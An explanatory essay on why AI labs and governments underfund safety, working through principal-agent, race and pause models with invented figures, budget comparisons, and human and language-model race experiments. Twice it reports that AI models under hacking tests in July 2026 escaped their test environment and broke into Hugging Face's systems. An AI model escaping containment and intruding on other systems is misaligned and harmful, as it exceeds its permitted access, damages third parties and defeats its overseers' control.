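A lab's managers have to divide their own limited attention. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, an influential 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains how rewards affect this kind of choice. The employer in their model has workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, teachers are paid by their pupils' test scores, which gives them a reason to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear thinking, even if parents care more about those.

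The same reasoning applies to a manager with ten weeks before a planned launch. (The numbers are invented.) The manager spends L weeks on getting the product ready and the other 10 − L on safety. On a flat salary, the manager would spend five weeks on each, because both seem important. Moving away from that division by d weeks is as unpleasant to the manager as losing d² thousand dollars. The lab pays a bonus of b thousand dollars for each week of launch work and c thousand for each week of safety work. The manager's payoff is then

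bL + c(10 − L) − (L − 5)²,

which is highest when

L = 5 + (b − c)/2.

With a launch bonus of $4,000 a week and no safety bonus, the manager spends seven weeks on the launch and three on safety. If the launch bonus is $10,000 a week, the manager spends no time on safety. The lab may consider safety more important, but that affects the manager's choice only if it changes the bonuses.

Only the difference between the two bonuses matters in this example, so the lab could restore the even division by making them equal. But the lab can see whether a product is on schedule, not how much danger a week of safety work removed. It could instead pay a bonus if no serious incident occurs. Suppose careful work reduces the chance of an incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A careless manager would collect the bonus 98 times out of 100, and a careful one 99 times. To offset $50,000 in launch bonuses, the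 lab would have to offer $5 million for avoiding an incident, and nearly all of that would reward luck rather than care.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who can't measure one task should often weaken the rewards for the others. In the example, that means paying no launch bonus. Their full model also lets people choose how hard to work, so weaker rewards can reduce total effort.

Another of their solutions is to give easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A lab that sets up a separate safety team on flat pay follows this advice. But the team still needs chips, and has to compete for them with teams that can point to launch dates and revenue. The Superalignment team seems to have had this problem, since separating the jobs protected its researchers' time but not its compute.

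Investors put similar pressure on a lab's most senior leaders. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify those prices. Investors can see revenue in a quarterly report, but not a catastrophe that safety work prevented.

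Anthropic has tried to weaken this link through its ownership structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of its directors. This structure changes the trustees' incentives more than their information, because they still have to judge safety work from what the company's staff can show them.

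Unlike the race models, the multitask argument applies even without a rival. A monopoly that rewarded its managers for launches would neglect safety too. Merging the labs, or getting them to agree on a slower pace, would therefore leave this cause of neglect in place unless the labs also changed how they reward people.

### Making safety measurable

Supporters of audits and release gates can answer that safety can be measured, but has been measured poorly so far. A release gate is a rule that blocks a launch until the product passes certain tests. It makes safety work a requirement for launching, so the manager no longer has to choose between the two. If passing takes three weeks, the manager with the $10,000 bonus spends three weeks on safety instead of none.

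A gate sets a minimum amount of safety work, but strong launch bonuses make it the maximum too. With a flat salary and no gate, the same manager would have spent five weeks on safety. If one week of preparing for the specific tests is enough to pass them, the manager will spend only one week. How well a gate works therefore depends on whether passing the tests is as hard as making the product safe.

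OpenAI's pause offers some support for the reply. Constantin reports that internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave strong results on 7 August 2026, and that OpenAI could not then rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI stopped some of its training partly because of that uncertainty. A written threshold and a test result thus changed how a leading lab used its compute, at a commercial cost.

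The other reason for the pause was an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Everyone could see this incident, and it happened during testing, before a release gate would have applied. To prevent such harm, labs would also need checks on training and internal use.

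Mills reports doubts about the independence of some safety evaluators, because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with the labs. AI systems are also very hard to review in real time, because they are complex and thousands of partly autonomous agents are already at work. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This should help with access, but outside experts still can't measure dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

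Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But by Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, a lab that gains from reporting a high safety share will put its effort into raising that share, and the easiest way to do so is to relabel mixed research. Dean and Larsen count misclassifying capability research among the evasions that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Audited reports like those Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* would have to deal with such misclassification.

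### From a share to a benchmark

These figures can't show that a lab spends too little on safety, because a share doesn't measure what one more chip or researcher would achieve. Anthropic's 6 percent is below the one sixth that each lab chooses in the invented three-lab race, and far below the half that would be best for the three labs jointly, but both fractions depend on assumptions about the prize and the danger that were chosen for convenience. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is a judgment about what is needed, and it can't be derived from what labs do now.

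The figures can't show that competition causes a low safety share either. A lab without rivals might devote 6 percent to safety because safety research needs few chips, or because the lab rewards its managers for launches. A lab in a close race might devote the same share because its customers demand reliable products.

Changes over time would be better evidence, because the race models mostly predict that a lab will give less to safety, or move faster, when a lead becomes more decisive. To test this, several labs would have to report repeatedly, using the same definitions. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes, according to IT之家, and accepts that comparing labs will take common methods and independent checks. The company also expects its numbers to change if the leading labs agree to slow down together. If such an agreement limited only the pace of development and let each lab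 choose its own safety share, the change in that share would give the first direct estimate of how much rivalry had reduced it.

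## States competing on several fronts

A government that wants to lead in AI has more fronts to supply than a lab does. It needs chips, the electricity to run them and people who know how to use them. It also wants AI in its armed forces, civil service and industries. Its resources are harder to move between these fronts than a lab's compute, and a surplus of electricity can't make up for a shortage of engineers. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that some great powers might struggle to shift much of their societies' resources into a research race.

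States also make rules, so they can shrink a rival's budget as well as divide their own. In 2022, the United States subsidised chip factories at home, barred the recipients from investing in the most advanced kind of factory in China or Russia, and tightened its limits on chip exports to China. The General Lotto formula shows why such rules are attractive. Two sides with equal budgets each win half of the total value. If one cuts the other's budget by a fifth, it wins 60 percent, the same share it would win by adding a quarter to its own budget.

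Part of a state's prize is security. A lab that comes second still has customers, but a government may fear that a rival with much better AI could dictate to it. Models of races between states represent this fear as enmity, which measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. Stafford and colleagues think that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

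### What governments spend on safety

The main American public body for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) describes plans to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The president's budget request for that year includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. CAISI's planned funding is about 2 percent of the amount requested for the supercomputers.

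Even the $28 million is only partly a safety budget. NIST wants the expansion to speed up innovation and spread American AI around the world. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists promoting adoption and tracking competition with China among CAISI's tasks, along with making the use of American AI secure.

Britain's ratio is higher. Its science and technology department allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. Over roughly the same four years, the public research funder UKRI will spend £1.6 billion on AI, or £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute therefore gets about £15 for every £100 that UKRI spends on AI. But UKRI also supports uses of AI such as detecting railway faults, so its AI budget is only a loose measure of spending on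 capability.

The institute's £240 million over four years is also 12 percent of the £2 billion the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports. Up to £500 million goes to the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025.

These figures leave out China and the EU. Government budgets for AI safety are also small compared with private ones. CAISI's proposed annual budget is less than a tenth of what Anthropic seems to have spent on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A state therefore affects the balance between capability and safety less through its safety budget than through its rules and the pressure it puts on its labs to hurry. Most models of races between states are about that hurry, specifically how much danger a state will accept to win.

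### Safer technology and the gap between rivals

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Choosing the more capable version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both states. A state that waits long enough can use the technology without danger, unless the race has ended by then.

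Better safety engineering can make this race more dangerous. In one case, losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. If the most capable version has a 22 percent chance of causing disaster, both states wait, and they deploy a weaker version only if the trailing state catches up. The model's formulas imply about a 4 percent chance that the race ends in disaster. If engineers reduce the danger of the most capable version to 15 percent, both states deploy it immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16 percent. Safety improvements beyond that point do reduce the risk, because the states are already taking the biggest risks they can.

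A close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys something it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean losing. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer when the leader is further ahead.

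Other countries could therefore reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get too far ahead to be caught. Stafford and colleagues favor reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model.

The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. Regular payments would be less reliable, because the leader would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. Shared knowledge lets the laggard rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the stakes are high, a laggard that is too far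 behind can't pressure the leader into making a deal.

### Knowing where a rival stands

States often don't know how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this problem in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, using a version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart, in which case both can be careful, or that they are almost level, in which case both cut precautions.

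Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. In the main example, public knowledge is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Capabilities in this example run from 0 to 1.44, and at a decisiveness of 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, states are safest when they don't know their own capabilities, but few governments could avoid knowing them.

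Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed that the race was close, which led Washington to speed up a programme it had not treated as urgent. These cases show that information changed the pace, but they are weaker evidence that either side took fewer precautions.

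Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. If AI develops in the same way, openness about capabilities would reduce the danger early in the race but could increase it near the end.

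Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each state takes 45 percent fewer precautions if both states' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count, provided that it wasn't taking every precaution in the latter case. This is partly because the states free ride on each other's precautions, as labs do.

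### Whether to accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each make a single choice, either to develop AGI at a steady pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c from the added danger.

As an invented example, suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a steady country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

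| | Rival keeps a steady pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a steady pace | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is less than 20, accelerating is the best response to either choice, and both countries end up worse off than if neither had accelerated. If c is more than 20, a country does best to keep a steady pace as long as it expects its rival to do so. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, however large c is, because it bears that cost either way. In general, the switch comes where

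c = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

where A is the value of being first, B the value of being second and x the steady country's chance of beating an accelerating one.

In a longer version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress until then. Suppose c is 10, so that a country would gain by accelerating in a single round, and each country keeps to whichever pace it chooses. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, a steady pace is stable as long as countries earn at least 0.53 more per round from it than from accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, they have to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when the countries think AGI is near.

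### A danger that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that is already under way. Suppose deploying AGI costs 6 and has a 60 percent chance of being safe. A safe AGI is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other state, while a catastrophe costs each state 60. A state that deploys first expects

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 − 6 = −6.

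A state that lets its rival deploy first expects −0.4 × 60 = −24. It therefore deploys, although it expects to lose by doing so. The expected loss of 24 from a catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice. A state will deploy once a safe AGI is worth more than 10, whether a catastrophe would mean a loss of 60 or 600. But the value above which deployment is worthwhile in itself rises from 50 to 410, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of values that lead to reckless deployment.

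A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it believes that its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 50 percent, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 6. This covers the cost of deployment, so the state will deploy however small the prize. The motive is stronger if a catastrophe would be worse.

The danger cancels out because the model assumes that a state's only alternative to deploying is to let its rival deploy immediately, with the same risk. If both states waited instead, neither would face the danger yet, and safety research would have time to reduce it.

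Reliable monitoring can make waiting reasonable by showing that the rival is far from ready. But if it later shows that the rival is about to deploy, a state may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can pose a similar danger when a race is highly decisive.

### When both states would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. In their model, each of two states races or pauses. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

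1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the result is. This is the logit form, with decisiveness equal to 1/σ. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state. If W is 1, a safe loss is worth nothing, so a C of 4 makes a catastrophe four times as bad as a safe win is good. The table shows the formulas' results when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

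| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Its chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the laggard less willing. Equal states need trust across a wide range of C, since each will pause only if it expects the other to. With a lead of 0.2, trust is no longer necessary, because the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above 1.4, and the laggard joins it if C is above 3.6.

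A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W is 0.5, equal states can sustain a joint pause when C is above 0.3, and they pause without needing trust when C is above 3.9. Lower decisiveness, meaning a higher σ, also makes it easier. If W is 1, equal states pause without needing trust when C is above 2.2 at a σ of 0.2, compared with 8.9 at a σ of 0.1. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

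### What one state's restraint achieves

The three models differ mainly in how much danger a state removes by holding back alone. In the pre-emption model, holding back removes none, because the rival deploys immediately and takes the same risk. In RAND's model, holding back prevents all the added danger if the rival also keeps a steady pace, and none if the rival accelerates.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, holding back lowers the chance of catastrophe whatever the rival does. If two equal states race, that chance is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still wins 18 percent of the time, and its superintelligence is then safe, so the chance falls to 12.3 percent. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, this reduction of 2.7 percentage points outweighs the better odds of winning that racing would bring. A state that can't change the danger at all won't hold back, however bad a catastrophe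 would be.

This result depends on an unusual definition of a pause. A pausing state in the model still develops superintelligence but takes full precautions, and if both states pause, one of them ends up with a safe version. Under an actual moratorium, a state that stopped work couldn't win against a rival that continued, so stopping alone would no longer reduce the danger. The result would then resemble RAND's coordination game, in which a joint halt can be stable but neither state would halt by itself.

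A leader's pause might still reduce the danger if the laggard makes progress largely by copying the leader, because the pause would then slow the laggard too. All three models leave out this effect.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onwards. But their polls are mostly American, and a joint pause requires both governments to take the danger seriously enough. The tasks of CAISI, the successor to the American safety institute, now include promoting adoption and tracking competition with China, which suggests that Washington still cares a great deal about winning.

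### One race or two

All of these models assume that both states want the same prize. Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that the United States may be concentrating more on frontier models, and China on getting AI into wide use. A Blotto model can represent this by letting the two states value the fronts differently.

Suppose the states have equal budgets and play a General Lotto game over three fronts. The safety front is a contest to become the country whose safety standards others adopt, since a Blotto front can't represent a shared danger. The values are invented, and the other figures are calculated from the equilibrium.

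| Front | Value to the US | Value to China | US share of budget | Chinese share of budget | US chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 60 | 30 | 55% | 27% | 75% |
| Adoption | 30 | 60 | 27% | 55% | 25% |
| Safety standards | 10 | 10 | 18% | 18% | 50% |

If China had the same priorities as the United States, both would put 60 percent of their budgets into frontier models, 30 percent into adoption and 10 percent into safety standards. With different priorities, neither state has to spend as much to win its favourite front, because its rival often leaves that front empty. Both can move resources to safety standards, which they value equally, so safety's share rises from 10 to 18 percent. Each state also expects to win fronts worth 57.5 to it instead of 50. Under a ratio contest with r = 1, however, safety's share rises only to 11 percent, so the benefit for safety depends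 on small spending advantages being decisive.

Different priorities would also weaken the argument for pre-emption, because the state that came second at the frontier would still have something it wanted. In the pre-emption model, if the second state keeps 40 percent of the value of a safe AGI, that value has to be five times as high before either state deploys early. In the moratorium model, a smaller loss from coming second lowers W, which makes a joint pause easier.

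The evidence for such a division is mixed. NIST wants CAISI to promote the global adoption of American AI, so the United States is competing for adoption too. Roussel and colleagues note that in China, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The fronts are also connected, since a country with better models can offer more useful products. If China came to believe that superintelligence would also settle the contest for adoption, it would have reason to value the frontier as highly as the United States does. With the values in the table, safety's predicted share would then fall back to 10 percent.

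## When contestants hold back: theory and experiments

In most of the models so far, each contestant chooses only once. Real labs and states choose repeatedly and can see at least some of what their rivals have done, so they can hold back on the condition that their rivals do too.

In the first section's race between Lab A and Lab B, each lab gets 40 if both are cautious and 30 if both are fast, while a fast lab gets 52.5 against a cautious one. Suppose they repeat this race for every new generation of models, and each plans to be cautious until the other goes fast, then go fast in every later race. Economists call this plan a *grim trigger*. A lab that goes fast first gains 12.5 in that race and loses 10 in every later one. It does better to stay cautious if it values each race at more than 56 percent as much as the one before, or 52 percent if a catastrophe would also end the series. Repetition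 therefore adds a safe equilibrium, but the dangerous one remains because a lab that expects the other to go fast still does best by going fast.

Some executives describe their own position in similar terms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

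### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists ask when profit-maximising firms would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of disaster may grow with the distance above the threshold.

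The annual figures below for the paper's main example are based on a time unit of 20 years. A firm that develops at top speed raises its own profit by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and a race that starts at the threshold harms them as much as a constant 4.5 percent annual chance of disaster.

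Each firm's future is worth 8 years of its current profit if both firms keep pace with the threshold, and 6.9 years if both race. Both therefore prefer that both keep pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Suppose a firm is on the threshold, two years of development ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader races at once because its future is then worth 6.9 years of profit, compared with 6.8 if it slows to the speed of safety until the rival draws level and then races.

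Let α be the rate at which full-speed development raises a firm's own profit, and β the rate at which it lowers the rival's. When firms respond only to the current state of the race, the outcome depends on how the danger compares with two limits:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2.5 percent a year in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that limit and (1 − g)α, or 5 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
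- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of pace. The upper limit is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone, and it is higher because the rival keeps racing.

In the pacing equilibrium, two equally advanced firms slightly above the threshold pause together until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short. If the danger above the threshold is a constant 4.5 percent a year, the formulas give a longest acceptable wait of about 2.5 years. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms forgo growth while they wait, so they prefer to race once they are too far ahead of safety. If one firm leads, the other races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it, sometimes after racing a little longer itself.

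Faster safety progress, danger that rises more steeply and more patience all favour pacing. Patience matters because the later stages of a race are the most dangerous, and an impatient firm gives them little weight. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. That favours racing, but faster safety progress also reduces what racing gains over pacing, and in this model the second effect is at least as strong.

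Even so, very fast safety progress may not remove the racing equilibrium. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, assuming that the danger is zero at the threshold and rises steadily beyond it. Each figure shows how many percentage points a year's worth of full-speed development beyond the threshold adds to the annual chance of disaster.

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Both racing and pacing | Only pacing |
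|---|---|---|---|
| Half the firms' top speed | below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.9 | above 1.9 |
| Almost the firms' top speed | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | above 1.0 |

When safety almost keeps up, racing brings hardly any extra profit but also hardly any danger, so neither clearly outweighs the other. But if the danger jumps as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, fast enough safety progress rules out the racing equilibrium, however small the jump. So whether better safety research could end a race by itself depends on how abruptly the danger begins.

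### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm can punish a rival for racing only after it finds out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals first see the capability when it is deployed. A firm that breaks the arrangement can therefore race unseen during the lag, and it keeps the lead it builds. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium, with the same profits and discounting as before and a constant danger above the threshold.

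| Chance of disaster per year above the threshold | Longest lag that still permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | 4 months |
| 3% | 21 months |
| 4.5% | 12 years |
| 5% or more | any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the lag.

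The model also assumes that a hidden capability is harmless until its owner deploys it. The AI models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 caused damage before any launch, so these figures may understate the danger of secrecy.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent and danger comes only from pushing the frontier further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium. Suppose a year of development raises the value of the prize by 3 percent, and the firms divide the prize through a logit contest with decisiveness k of 0.1 per year. Both firms then stop by the time the danger reaches 8 percent a year (the 3 percent plus half of k). If their shares of the prize were fixed, they would stop at 3 percent. A more decisive contest can therefore lead the firms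 to accept more danger, but there is still a limit to how much.

That limit disappears when firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and if the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Suspicion that the rival may be a type that never stops has a similar effect. In a version where both firms would already prefer to stop together, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms almost always stop.

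At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make early stopping unstable. When firms can detect sooner that a rival has stopped, they lose less by waiting for proof, so each prefers to stop second. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough that the firm that stops first loses very little.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does best to defect whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes this view of the AGI race to people who favour racing, and rejects it. In a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, so there is a safe equilibrium and an unsafe one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race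 to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because its dangers make each side better off holding back if the other does.

A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduces the dispute to one inequality. Winning with a safe AI is worth W, losing to a rival's safe AI costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs both sides D. Whoever builds superintelligence first causes a catastrophe with probability q, and if nobody builds it, nothing changes. A state that builds while its rival pauses expects (1 − q)W − qD. It therefore prefers to keep a joint pause if

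q > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when q exceeds 10 percent. The post partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That claim would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

The cost of losing doesn't appear in the inequality, because a state that breaks a joint pause doesn't risk losing the race. But that cost does affect how much a state has to trust its rival. The post's payoffs imply the following when D equals 9W.

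| Chance that the winner causes a catastrophe (q) | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| below 10% | no assurance is enough |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

If losing were three times as bad, the 81 percent would rise to 90. A race can therefore have the payoffs of a stag hunt and still be very hard to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, thinks any arms control around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because a country could easily break out of it. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, but treats them as separate from the problem of incentives.

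Other objections concern the payoffs. One commenter argues that the prize could be as large as the loss, since the winner might shape the whole long-term future. Leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might also value winning far more than the post assumes. Either change raises the level of danger at which a pause becomes stable. The same commenter thinks losing may be tolerable, because a rival would probably share many of one's values. If losing is less bad than winning is good, and q is very low, both sides prefer a race to a joint pause, which game theorists call a Deadlock game. However, if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a state might do best to pause whatever its rival did.

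The two sides must also agree about the danger. Suppose one state puts q at 5 percent and the other puts it at 20 percent, with D again equal to 9W. The first state builds regardless of what the second does, and the second, knowing this, builds too. Roussel and colleagues, whose model contains both kinds of game, likewise assume that the two states share one estimate of the cost of losing control. They leave differing beliefs for later work.

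The disagreement is thus more about the sizes of q, W and D than about the structure of the race. Even the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, whose title mentions the prisoner's dilemma, becomes a coordination game once accelerating adds enough danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly suggests that counting cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

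### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Players earned a little in every round, and more when they chose unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

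Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk, m, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

Suppose first that each player must be either safe or unsafe for the whole race. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a player's expected points are as follows.

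| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − m) | 68 × (1 − m) |

If m is below about 0.52, unsafe play is the only equilibrium. Within that range, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if m is above 0.13, because both players would be better off if both were safe. Below 0.13, both are better off if both are unsafe, so the game is Deadlock. Between 0.52 and 0.92, safe play and unsafe play are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 0.92, safe play is the only equilibrium.

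When players can react to each other, playing safe unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the experiment, because a rival can choose unsafe development once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies considered is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

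The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. In that analysis, 97 people played at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 105 at 60 percent and 136 at 90 percent. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 percent at both higher levels. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general taste for gambling would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

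The main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing so were about 2.4 times as high. Players here saw each other's moves and responded to them, whereas entrants in the Blotto tournaments hardly changed their plans for new opponents.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappears or reverses. It is also hard to separate the effect of falling behind from the effect of facing an unsafe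 rival, since players usually fall behind because their rival was unsafe.

The experiment differs from an AI race in ways that limit what we can learn from it about safety spending. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn at most £5 more. A player's unsafe choices could wipe out only that player's earnings, and finishing second was a protection. The experiment therefore tests whether rivalry leads people to take risks, but not whether they free ride on each other's precautions or hold back because a catastrophe would harm everyone. Players also chose between two options in each round rather than dividing a budget, so the share of safe choices isn't equivalent to the safety share in the earlier models.

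### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
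| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

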